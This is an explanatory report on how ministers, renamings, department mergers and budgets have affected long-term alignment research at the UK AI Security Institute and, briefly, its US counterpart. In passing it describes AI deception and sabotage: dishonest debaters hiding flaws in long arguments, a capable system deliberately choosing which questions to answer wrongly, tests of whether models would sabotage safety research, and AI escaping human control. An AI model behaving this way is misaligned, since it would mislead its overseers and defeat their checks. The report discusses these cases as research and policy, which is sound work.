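# Political continuity and long-horizon alignment research in government

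## Why some alignment research takes years, and how political change reaches it

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. AI companies, universities and nonprofit organisations do most of it. Governments have done some since November 2023, when the United Kingdom opened a state institute to study the risks of advanced AI and other countries began to follow. Such institutes answer to ministers, who can be replaced after elections, reshuffles and changes of leader. Some alignment problems seem to need steady work by the same people for longer than many ministers stay in post, and it is unclear whether a government body can provide that.

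These institutes mostly do evaluation, which means testing what an existing AI model can do and how it behaves. That usually takes weeks or months, because the model's launch date sets the deadline. *Our Research Agenda*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), refers to "time-bound pre-deployment testing". By the time it was published, AISI had built more than 80 automated tests of skill at cyber-attack, which it supplements with sessions in which human specialists probe the limits of what a model can do. In spring 2026 AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and reported that it was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish, a finding that officials could use in the week it arrived.

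Alignment research is mostly about models that nobody has built yet, so no launch will show whether a method works. A long-horizon programme here means one in which researchers plan for three years or more before anyone can judge the main result. A single team can do both this work and shorter-term evaluation of current models. In April 2026, for example, AISI published an evaluation on an alignment topic, testing whether current models would sabotage AI safety research.

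### Two slow problems

Developers today train models partly on human judgements of their answers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Benjamin Hilton, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, starts from the concern that this may stop working once systems match or exceed people on a wide range of tasks, because people may no longer be able to judge the systems' actions efficiently. One proposed solution is debate, in which two strong systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. The judge cannot work out the answer alone but can perhaps check the one step on which the debaters disagree. If lies are easier to expose than to defend, training the systems to win also trains them to be honest.

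Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Irving said that Beth Barnes, whom he had hired at OpenAI, then ran debates between people. Two debaters argued over the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who had not seen the problem. Barnes found tricks that let the lying debater win, changed the rules to block them, and ran the debates again. These rounds went quickly at first, but the experiments stalled because a liar could build a long, plausible argument containing a mistake that neither debater could find. When the honest debater objected, the liar replied that anyone who knew of a flaw ought to be able to point to it.

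Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can produce such an argument in polynomial time, while an honest one would need exponential time to refute it. Suppose, for illustration, that the dishonest debater's work grows as the square of the number of steps, while the honest debater's doubles with every step. An argument of 50 steps would then take the dishonest debater 2,500 units of work and the honest one about 10<sup>15</sup>.

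AISI's alignment team took up a possible repair, in which one debater breaks a claim into parts and the other puts a probability on each part, so that nobody has to locate the exact flaw. It may work only under a strict stability assumption, roughly that small errors in those probabilities do not swing the final answer. In May 2025 the team set out, in the AI Security Institute's *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, what else a developer would have to show:

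- that training really taught the systems to play the game well;
- that the game rewards correct answers;
- that behaviour stays similar after release;
- that being right most of the time is enough.

The last of these is harder than it sounds. Learning theory might one day guarantee that a system answers all but a small fraction ε of questions correctly. If ε is 0.001, a system that answers a million questions still gets about a thousand wrong. Those errors might do little damage if they were random, but a capable and dishonest system could choose which questions to get wrong. The team wrote that it was far from able to make a safety case of this kind. A year later, Irving said there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

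The problem remains unsolved after several rounds of work, though no single team has worked on it continuously. Irving has moved from OpenAI to Google DeepMind to AISI, and now to Resolution, a nonprofit he co-founded in 2026.

Research like this suffers when people leave, because each repair depends on knowing why the last one failed, and some of that knowledge is probably not written down.

AISI's team made the partly contrary point that most of its open problems are modular, so an outside mathematician could solve one without understanding the whole scheme. Both points can be true, because the people solving individual problems can change as long as whoever keeps track of how the pieces fit together stays.

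Computing power matters too, even for research that begins as theory. Researchers must train debating systems to learn whether obfuscated arguments occur in practice, and current models cannot sustain the long exchanges the theory concerns. Irving said their accuracy decays after a couple of turns, so researchers must repeat the experiments on each stronger generation. One indication of the cost is the $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving that Resolution announced in 2026. Of that, $108 million is the base amount and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant covers several approaches, and debate is only one of them.

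Alignment research is also hard to judge by quarterly results. A good year may end in a proof that a promising method fails. A developer about to rely on that method would badly want to know this, but a minister who asked for progress would have little to announce.

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity, is slow for somewhat different reasons. If it succeeded fully, an overseer could look for dishonesty without trusting anything the model writes. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express a model's activity using many candidate concepts, only a few of them active at once. Researchers hope that people can recognise these concepts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as valuable, but presents its new results as preliminary, like a colleague's remarks at a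 lab meeting. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is devoted to the field's unsolved questions and has authors from more than a dozen companies, universities and nonprofits.

Turning a useful tool into evidence strong enough to rely on is the slow step. AISI's alignment team thought it unclear whether interpretability would scale to a sufficient understanding of advanced models, and proposed the narrower goal of finding inputs that would bring out a model's bad behaviour, without decoding the whole network. Even that requires people who know the tools well, access to the model's internals, and enough computing power to run large models and train further networks on their activity. In his farewell essay *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving conceded that research needing full access to the internals of the most capable models goes most smoothly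 inside an AI company. A team that has to report every three months will be tempted to publish striking pictures of single concepts and put off the harder question of what the method misses.

The claim that alignment research takes years calls for some caution, because much of the supporting testimony comes from people who do the work and seek funding for it. Resolution is also betting that AI systems will speed up the theoretical work, since a computer can check a proof more easily than a vague research idea.

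### What a government AI institute is

A government AI institute is a state body set up to study the risks of advanced AI. The UK, the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea all have one. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* found that the earliest were technical bodies with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers, and that their work centred on evaluation. The UK's institute (AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute, listed evaluations and foundational safety research as separate functions from the start. It is now a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with over 100 technical staff. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI relies on goodwill because it cannot compel a company to hand over a model. The paper also reports that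 in September 2026 the White House asked leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access resumed after 17 days. An interruption like that disrupts evaluation immediately but has little effect on purely theoretical research.

### How politics reaches a research team

Ordinary administrative decisions can end alignment research even if no minister cancels it, and sometimes no one intends that result.

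Political change reaches research most directly through a new remit, meaning a change in what a body is officially told to work on. A minister gives a speech or writes a letter, and managers then review which projects still fit. In February 2025 Peter Kyle (2025), then the UK technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that AISI's focus was on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. LBC's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that the agency was no longer focusing on bias. A project that no longer fits may keep its staff for a while, but its managers can no longer cite the remit to justify the next post. However, a remit's wording is an imperfect guide to what a body will work on. AISI published its alignment agenda less than three months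 after Kyle's letter.

An institute's name can change with or without its remit, and outsiders have to guess how much the new name matters. When the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, Carvao (2025) read the change as a shift in national priorities towards speed and competitiveness. A researcher choosing between job offers may read it the same way and act on that well before any project changes.

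Departmental mergers affect alignment research less directly. Governments create, merge, divide and abolish departments, which British officials call machinery-of-government changes, and a directorate such as AISI moves with its parent department's work. The new department may have different pay scales, security rules and aims for research. AISI says it has built a "unique structure" within government so that it can operate like a startup. Such arrangements depend on permission, which the institute may have to seek again after a merger.

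Budget decisions can hurt long-term research even when total funding stays the same. A team with money for one year cannot safely promise a three-year post or sign a long contract for computing power. It can promise an evaluation, so it tends to choose shorter work when deciding what to start next. UK spending reviews, which set departments' planned budgets for several years, ease the problem but do not remove it, because a department can still move money between its programmes.

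Dismissals fall hardest on new organisations where the rules make recent recruits the easiest to remove. *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025), by the US policy analyst Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, gives a clear example. On the first day of the second Trump administration, the federal personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees, a category that covers new hires and some people who have changed post. Almost everyone at the institute was on probation. The office later clarified that it was not ordering dismissals, and the institute avoided them, but a general cost-cutting measure not aimed at AI could have removed nearly all its staff. A hiring freeze works more slowly. Nobody loses a job, but the team cannot replace anyone who leaves, and a group of eight theorists can shrink to five within a year or two.

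A change of director matters because somebody has to defend slow projects when posts and computing time are short, and the new director may have other interests. Senior researchers also face a steady pull towards whatever the government needs that week. Irving wrote that when he began at AISI, he spent about 80% of his technical advising on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). By the end, he wrote, about 20% went to alignment and 80% was spread across most of the institute's research teams. He describes this with pleasure, and it was probably good for the institute, but it left the institute's best-known debate theorist with less time for debate.

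Finally, researchers who expect a cut or a change of course can leave before it comes, and those with the best offers elsewhere can leave soonest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI pays less than the private sector, and Irving says AISI finds strong junior people much more easily than senior ones, so an experienced researcher is hard to replace. But it is difficult to tell from outside why someone left. Irving himself left for family reasons, and wrote that friction with the rest of government had in many ways fallen during his time there. Counting every departure after a change of minister as political would overstate the effect.

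### The organisation, its remit, its team and its agenda

Four things may or may not survive a political change. The first is the organisation, meaning its legal or administrative existence and its budget line. The second is its remit, which is what the government tells it to do. The third is its team, meaning the particular people who work there. The fourth is its research agenda, which is the problems the team is trying to solve and its plan for solving them.

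Suppose a small country's institute has eight people working on debate. After an election, the new minister keeps the institute and all its staff but tells them to concentrate on online fraud, and within a month they are writing fraud tests. The organisation and team have survived, but the institute has lost its old remit and agenda. Two years later another minister restores the old remit word for word. By then the team has broken up because five of the eight have left for companies. Their replacements know fraud testing but nothing about debate, so nobody at the institute can resume the agenda. One of the five has since moved to a university and restarted the work from the old notes with a foundation's money, so the agenda continues outside government.

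The institute existed throughout, but its research was interrupted in the first month. Checking only whether the institute still existed would miss that interruption.

A milder change has taken place in Britain, where part of AISI's alignment team and part of its agenda have moved to a nonprofit, Resolution, without any minister forcing the move. Resolution announced in 2026 that its people included researchers from the team, and one of its main lines of work is scalable oversight, the family of methods that includes debate. AISI itself has stayed in place and still lists alignment as part of its mission.

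### Four positions on government's part

Ball comes close to the view that government should stick to short evaluation work. He calls measuring risks that could cause catastrophic harm "obviously a government function", and he would keep the US institute and raise its funding. He thinks it could later help with evaluation well beyond catastrophic risk, because until somebody can measure what AI systems do, regulators cannot write objective rules and businesses cannot tell whether they comply. He does not argue there against alignment research in government. Brookings, a Washington think tank, published a similar call for a government role in assessing and mitigating AI risks, "under whatever name".

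Others accept a larger research role but want insulation, meaning arrangements that make it harder for politicians to redirect, defund or close a body. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with contributors from industry, academia and civil society, recommended turning AISI into an arm's-length body, one whose own leadership takes the daily decisions, with "operational freedom and limited political control". According to the paper, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was supposed to become independent, never did, and lost effectiveness as a result. The paper's proposed tasks for AISI were mainly the science of evaluation, standards and support for outside assessors, so it is stronger evidence of support for insulation than for long alignment programmes. The government of the day held a similar view. Kyle said in November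 2024, as Tech Monitor reported, that a coming bill would make the institute independent of its department, and ministers told the UK Parliament that the law would give it a statutory footing.

A third camp would keep the work near the head of government, where decisions are made. Evidence of this view comes more from appointments and habits than from any manifesto. The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertises its backing from No. 10, the prime minister's office. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. Two months later, AISI's directors wrote directly to the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Irving's reasoning is that researchers inside government are close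 to national security staff and to policy, and that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. He also thinks that officials who see results from a team's unusual freedoms tend to grant it more.

The remaining position is that government should pay outside researchers to do long-term research. AISI's alignment team planned to break the field into well-defined problems, find experts in areas such as complexity theory who were not yet working on alignment, and fund them. It thought existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists. When the UK government launched a fund for this in 2025, Irving called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, with money or other support from Canadian and Australian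 public bodies, AI companies and philanthropic funders. The institute said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to make other academic grants. Cavanaugh and Camilleri give becoming a research funder as an example of what AISI should avoid. They want it to deepen its own work on a few neglected topics, such as ways to verify and trace what AI agents do.

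## The record in the United Kingdom, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 the body now called AISI has had four names and two parent departments, and has worked under two governing parties and at least three technology secretaries. Because it has published an alignment agenda, outsiders can ask how each change affected the research as well as the organisation. They can follow the alignment team through its papers, agenda and departures, but not through a yearly headcount, because the staff numbers ministers quote cover the whole institute.

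### From a taskforce to an institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Ministers modelled it on the taskforce that bought Britain's Covid vaccines, and at first they wanted it to help the country build and adopt AI as well as make AI safe. In June they chose as its chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly warned about a race towards very powerful AI. By September the taskforce was called the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. The work on adopting AI stayed with other officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

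Within seven months, the body's purpose changed from building and adopting AI to studying its dangers, without an election or a new prime minister. That was good for alignment research, which could now be done as part of the institute's foundational safety research. But ministers could move the remit away from safety just as quickly.

The £100 million was start-up money and had no act of Parliament behind it. But the founding plan of November 2023 included a promise to keep annual funding at its 2024/25 level until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. That is a long commitment for a new government body, although the condition left later ministers plenty of room to reduce the funding.

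The institute had to recruit almost all its researchers, and by May 2024 it had a little over 30 technical staff. Irving, who had long been interested in debate, had joined by then. The alignment work at that stage probably depended more on whom the institute had managed to hire than on its official remit.

### The change of party in July 2024

Labour won the general election of July 2024, and Peter Kyle replaced Michelle Donelan as technology secretary. As far as anyone can tell from outside, AISI survived with its remit, team and agenda intact. Hogarth stayed on as chair. In October, Kyle's department opened applications for £8.5 million of grants that Donelan had announced in May for research on how society could withstand the effects of AI. Seven weeks after the election, Irving published an account of the institute's work on safety cases, and the same line of work produced the debate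 safety case sketch the following spring.

The new Labour ministers did not feel bound by their predecessors' promises on AI. In August 2024 they shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects: £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500 million for computing power that British researchers would share. They said the Conservatives had announced the projects without setting the money aside. Labour revived the Edinburgh supercomputer in June 2025. A research project can evidently lose most of a year this way without any minister deciding that it was a bad idea.

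AISI was cheaper than a supercomputer and already had staff, so closing it would have saved little and caused a public dispute. Labour also supported it and planned to strengthen it by giving it a statutory footing. The election therefore tested whether the institute could survive a change of governing party, but only under a new government that supported it.

### The new name and the research agenda

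Kyle announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. He also announced a new team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study the use of AI in crime. Comparing AISI's founding plan of November 2023 with its May 2025 research agenda shows fairly clearly which topics gained emphasis and which lost it.

| Topic | Founding plan, November 2023 | Research agenda, May 2025 |
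|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included |
| Cyber-attack | Included | Included |
| Fraud, child sexual abuse and other crime | No separate heading | Added, as criminal misuse |
| Systems acting beyond human control | Included | Included, as autonomous systems |
| Strength of developers' safeguards | Included | Included |
| Manipulation of users | Included, under effects on society | Included, as human influence |
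| Bias and discrimination | Included, under effects on society | Dropped |
| Better methods of evaluation | Included | Included |
| Control (containing a model that may be misaligned) | No separate heading | Added |
| Alignment | Covered only by general wording on safer systems | Added as an area of its own |

Bias clearly lost priority under the new name. Alignment gained, at least on paper, since it went from a general phrase to a research area with a team and a detailed plan. The debate safety case sketch appeared in the same month as the agenda, and a paper on the possible repair to debate followed within weeks.

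There are two plausible explanations for why alignment research survived the change of wording. The first is that it fits reasonably well within a focus on security, because a powerful system that escapes human control is a security problem by any definition. The second is that the change came too late to affect research published in May, which had probably been under way for months and whose researchers had joined an institute with "Safety" in its name. The two explanations lead to different expectations about the next change of remit. If alignment research survived because it suited the minister's priorities, a minister with other priorities could end it.

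A researcher who had joined in 2024 to study discrimination by AI systems would describe the same month differently, because a speech and a letter ruled out a line of research that the founding plan had explicitly included. AISI's record looks reassuring partly because alignment happened to remain within its remit.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had a harder time with the same minister. It is a charity with its own trustees, so it is formally much more independent than AISI. In 2024 the Conservative government announced, in *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*, that it would raise the Turing's funding to £100 million. In July 2025 Kyle wrote to urge the institute to concentrate on defence and national security, and told it that its longer-term funding could be reviewed. That September, after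 months of staff unrest, its chief executive announced that she would leave. The trustees' independence gave the institute little protection because one department supplied so much of its money. Over this short period, agreement with the minister's priorities seems to have protected research better than legal independence did.

### A new minister and the Alignment Project

Kyle's department launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, with £15 million for alignment research outside government. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary in September, but the project continued and grew as OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined the original backers. By the end of the first round it had awarded over £27 million.

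The AI Security Institute lists sixteen funders, itself included, without giving their shares.

| Kind of funder | Members |
|---|---|
| British public bodies | AISI; UK Research and Innovation (the main research funder); the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, which backs high-risk research) |
| Canadian and Australian bodies | Canadian AI Safety Institute; Canadian Institute for Advanced Research; Australia's AI Safety Institute, through its industry department |
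| Companies | OpenAI; Anthropic; Microsoft; Amazon Web Services |
| Charitable and investment funds | Schmidt Sciences; AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; Halcyon Futures; Safe AI Fund; Sympatico Ventures; Renaissance Philanthropy |

Grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million, and the average was about £450,000. Successful applicants could also get more cloud computing than a university can usually offer, introductions to private investors, and regular conversations with a researcher on AISI's alignment team.

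The institute's description of the scheme gives the size of the grants but not their length, though the size limits how long they could fund research. If a postdoctoral researcher costs a university £100,000 a year including overheads, the average grant would pay for two researchers for a little over two years, and the smallest would pay for one for six months. Only grants near the top of the range could fund a small group for a long-horizon programme of three years or more. Most of the others would need a renewal or money from another funder to support such a programme, and AISI did not expect to run a similar round in 2026.

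A signed grant would probably survive a change of policy, though it has less legal protection than one might expect. British government grant agreements commonly let the department end an award early on written notice, including for lack of money. But a minister who used such a clause against sixty research groups would save at most the unspent part of £27 million and would annoy universities, two allied governments and four large technology companies. Those consequences are a better deterrent than anything in the contract. A minister who wanted to stop the work could more easily let the grants run out and decline to open another round.

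Having several funders also helps, because a British minister has no power over what Schmidt Sciences or the Canadian government chooses to give. How much it helps depends on who holds each contract. If the outside money passes through AISI, a decision in London could still hold up a grant that a foundation in New York has paid for.

Funding from OpenAI and Anthropic raises a different concern, because the two companies build the systems that this research is supposed to make safe and would gain from results suggesting that existing methods are adequate. There are sixteen funders and an expert advisory board, so no single company controls the choice of projects. But if the government contributed less after a change of policy, the companies would provide a larger share of the remaining money.

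Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should not hand out grants. They argue that its technical staff are its most valuable asset and must not be overstretched, so it should do only what others cannot, and other public bodies already make grants well. The point has some force here because the Alignment Project promises its grantees expert attention. AISI's alignment team has only a handful of theorists, and giving each of 60 projects half an hour a week would take 30 hours, most of one person's working week, not counting the time needed to read applications and progress reports.

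In AISI's defence, an ordinary research council would struggle to supply that expert attention. A complexity theorist who has never worked on AI needs somebody to explain which version of a problem matters and why last year's solution failed. Having sixty groups in universities and nonprofits also helps the research survive, because they do not stop work when a minister rewrites AISI's remit and can keep an agenda going after the team that wrote it has broken up.

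The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to draw up research agendas with ARIA on a few neglected subjects, help set priorities and lend its technical teams. ARIA and UK Research and Innovation already help to fund the Alignment Project. One of them could take over the applications, contracts and payments, while AISI's researchers choose the problems and advise the people working on them. That would answer most of the objection and make the grants less exposed to the next change in AISI's remit.

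### The abolition of the science department

Andy Burnham, also of the Labour Party, became prime minister in July 2026. On 22 July his government announced that it would break up DSIT, which had housed AISI from the start. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service went to an enlarged culture department. Science and innovation went to the business department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

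The Cabinet Office presented AISI's move as part of a drive to get the civil service to use AI more, and its stated reasons had little to do with the dangers of AI. The same announcement created an AI Taskforce, unrelated to the one of 2023, to pursue "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". AISI seems to have moved with the rest of the government's AI work because it was part of the same portfolio. In November, Burnham told MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. If one administration can change its emphasis that much in four months, the reasons it gives for moving an institute are a poor guide to what it will want from that institute a year later.

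Some things did not change. Kanishka Narayan, AI minister since September 2025, kept the brief and gained a seat at the cabinet table. In October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) gave the number of technical experts at the institute as over a hundred, the same figure AISI had been using in its job advertisements. AISI's website was out of date, and the footer of the page where it posted de Zoete and Burnikell's letter on 30 November still placed the institute in DSIT.

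The break-up did separate AISI from some of its natural partners. Under DSIT, one secretary of state had been responsible for all three British funders of the Alignment Project, AISI, UK Research and Innovation and ARIA. The July plan put AISI under the Cabinet Office and the science portfolio under the business department. Narayan has a role in both departments, which should help, but another joint round of grants may now need agreement from two sets of officials and money from two budgets.

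AISI also lost its two best-known technical leaders from full-time work in 2026. Irving, its chief scientist, went to Resolution. In September the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung, who had helped set up the institute and build its research programme, would step back from two full-time roles, as its chief technology officer and as the prime minister's adviser on AI. Leung remains vice-chair of the institute. Both had personal reasons, so it would be wrong to attribute either loss to Burnham's reorganisation. But the effect on a young institute may be much the same, because the officials changed that year too, and Irving and Leung were the people best placed to explain to the new ones why a slow theoretical project deserved its computing time.

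It is too soon to say how the move affected alignment research itself. Papers are a slow indicator, since those published in autumn 2026 rest largely on work begun under the old department. New posts, computing allocations and the subjects of the next grants would be better evidence, but most of those decisions will be made in 2027.

Being closer to the prime minister helps a team that needs exceptions to civil service rules on pay and hiring, but it also exposes the institute more directly to whoever holds the office. For three years, AISI could appeal to both the technology secretary and Downing Street, so it could still have the support of one if the other lost interest. No position in Whitehall can protect it from the decisions of foreign governments. In September, the White House asked AI companies to delay giving AISI their new models.

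### What happened to the money

AISI had £66 million for 2025/26. In the spending review of June 2025, the government gave it £240 million as part of £2 billion for its AI plans, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. In October 2025, DSIT (2025) published the yearly figures, which were £60 million for each year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, 9% less in cash terms than in 2025/26.

Inflation makes the cut larger. The table assumes that prices rise by 2% a year.

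| Financial year | Planned budget (£ million) | Value in 2025/26 prices (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 66 | 66.0 |
| 2026/27 | 60 | 58.8 |
| 2027/28 | 60 | 57.7 |
| 2028/29 | 60 | 56.5 |
| 2029/30 | 60 | 55.4 |

By the last year the institute would have 16% less to spend in real terms than in 2025/26, or 19% less if inflation ran at 3%. The effective cut would probably be larger, because AISI's main costs are specialists whom AI companies also want to hire and computing power to study models that get larger each year.

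Over the same period, the same plan was to raise UK Research and Innovation's budget by 13% in cash and the National Measurement System's by 12%, and to more than double ARIA's. Apart from AISI, the only programme with less money in 2029/30 than in 2025/26 was Britain's contribution to European Union research schemes, partly because a temporary guarantee was ending. AISI accounts for less than 0.5% of the plan's total, so the Treasury did not need the saving.

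In a footnote, DSIT said the money was "to maintain current operations". That could sustain an alignment team for a while, but the team could grow only if another shrank. DSIT also told readers to treat all its figures as a guide. It intended to shift money between years and programmes, and to "deprioritise" investments that were not delivering the expected outcomes. This is sensible for most research but awkward for alignment, because an official could easily record a useful negative result as a failure to deliver.

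The figures covered four years, which is more than many research teams get. They run to March 2030, past the latest date for the next general election, August 2029. The department that published them ceased to exist less than nine months later.

The budget then rose sharply. On 24 October 2026 the Treasury announced "an additional £120 million investment" in AISI (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). That is half as much again as the whole four-year plan, and it came a year after DSIT had settled on a flat budget. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) lists it in a package of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, which the chancellor, John Healey, confirmed on 28 October.

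The Treasury did not specify a period for spending the £120 million, which matters a great deal for long-term research. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the money would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million, and AISI could offer three-year posts and sign long contracts for computing power. Spread over two years, it would raise the budget to £120 million a year, which would then fall back to £60 million. If it all had to be spent in one year, the institute would have £180 million followed by £60 million. Its managers would then be wise to spend the extra money on equipment, outside contracts and short evaluations, because they could not keep any extra staff.

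The Treasury did not reserve any of the money for alignment either. It said the money was for staying at the forefront of understanding what AI can do and what risks it brings, by testing new systems, doing research and developing technical standards. Alignment could count as research, but it would have to compete with all other research for the funding. By the end of November, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gave a larger figure of £500 million, covering tests of advanced AI, cyber defence and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. It is very hard to trace money from the Budget to the salaries of alignment theorists.

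AISI may not benefit most from the government's concern about AI escaping control. The same Budget gave £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit, which, as Koopman reported, will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended limits. The unit will need people with some of the same skills as AISI's researchers. It will also deal with incidents, which ministers can point to more easily than to theoretical results.

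Resolution's base grant of $108 million is larger than AISI's entire planned budget for a year. This single philanthropic grant did more for long-horizon alignment research than anything that can be traced in the British budget.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

Four months after the move to the Cabinet Office, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page letter about the risks of advanced AI. De Zoete had advised Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, on AI and was now warning a Labour one. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day and asked AISI to publish it. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives a transcript in which he credits Sunak with founding the institute and calls it "a global asset". While it lasts, such praise across party lines may be worth more to AISI than a clause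 in a bill.

The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They stressed their uncertainty but believed that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes a passage in which they wrote that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that they knew of no reliable evidence that these would be adequate for much more capable systems. The alignment team had reached much the same view in its agenda of May 2025. Eighteen months later, a department had been abolished and the team's central worry had reached the prime minister.

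The directors backed the warning with AISI's own measurements. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reported that AISI had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Over a three-year research programme, the length of those tasks would grow about 23-fold if it doubled every eight months and almost 150-fold if it doubled every five. A team that begins a three-year project on today's models can therefore expect very different ones by the end, although these figures measure skill at hacking, not how hard the models are to align.

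The passages Burnham read out describe a danger but contain no requests. The government made requests that day, several of them to AISI. The Prime Minister's Office said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, which was only weeks away. Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that wanted independent evaluation of their models. He also asked the companies to be open about what they were finding and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. In October, Narayan had already promised the institute a significant role in technical standards.

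None of the measures in that announcement was a programme of alignment research. This is understandable, because a prime minister about to take over the G20 presidency needs something to show other leaders, and AISI can draft standards in weeks. But the directors had warned of a gap in alignment, and their institute got more evaluation and standards work. A popular institute can lose time for long-term research in this way even if nobody cuts its budget or changes its remit.

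Burnham suggested to MPs that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", could check how developers manage risks. This might eventually help government researchers get the full access to models that some alignment research needs, while remaining public employees. It is unclear whether companies would let them do research rather than only inspect.

### How far one country's experience goes

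AISI has lasted three years, but this is only weak evidence that its risk of closure is low. An institute with a one-in-three risk of closure every year, high enough to alarm anyone planning a three-year project, would still have about a 30% chance of surviving its first three years.

The British changes were also less disruptive than they look in a list. Every government since 2023 has wanted an institute of this kind, and the public case for one grew stronger as AI systems became more capable and AI-assisted attacks more common. It is impossible to separate what AISI's own arrangements achieved from what rising alarm would have achieved for almost any AI security body. A few years of slow progress in AI, or a government that saw AI security work as an obstacle to growth, would test those arrangements harder.

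In Britain, the research agenda, the organisation and its staff changed separately. A minister dropped bias from the agenda but kept AISI. AISI then lost its chief scientist and some of its alignment researchers while its political standing was rising. Meanwhile, the alignment agenda spread to some sixty outside projects and a well-funded nonprofit, so it may now depend less on AISI than it did in 2025. The American institute did not have as friendly a political succession, because the president who took office in January 2025 had declared that he wanted to undo the previous administration's AI policy.

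## The record in the United States, with Canada, Japan and South Korea for comparison

The US AI Safety Institute began in the same week as the British one, in November 2023. It did useful evaluation, but it had hardly started on alignment research when Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. Most of what it lost was therefore research it might have done later, which is difficult to measure and best judged from its plans and appointments in 2024.

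### What the institute planned in 2024

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that gave federal agencies a long list of tasks on AI, and two days later the administration announced the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised Biden on economic policy, became its first director in February 2024.

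In May 2024 the institute published a strategy to test advanced models, write guidelines on evaluating AI and reducing its risks, and do its own technical research, for example on detecting AI-generated content, keeping models secure and building safeguards. As in AISI's founding plan, alignment had no heading of its own, though it could have come under safeguards.

The institute's appointments were more promising. In April 2024 the commerce secretary named Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. He had run the team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models, founded a nonprofit for theoretical alignment research, and written the 2018 debate proposal with Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei. For a time, the British and American governments employed two of that paper's three authors. Christiano's announced duties, however, were in evaluation. He was to design and run tests for capabilities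 that matter to national security, and to advise on reducing the risks.

The institute could not have afforded much more. Its first budget, in March 2024, was $10 million, according to the wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*. If a technical specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 of them and leave nothing for computing power.

Even so, in its first year the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and worked with AISI to test a new model from each company before launch. It also set up a task force with defence, energy and intelligence agencies to test models for dangerous capabilities. In January 2025 it issued a second draft of guidance on preventing people from misusing powerful models, to which NIST attached appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse.

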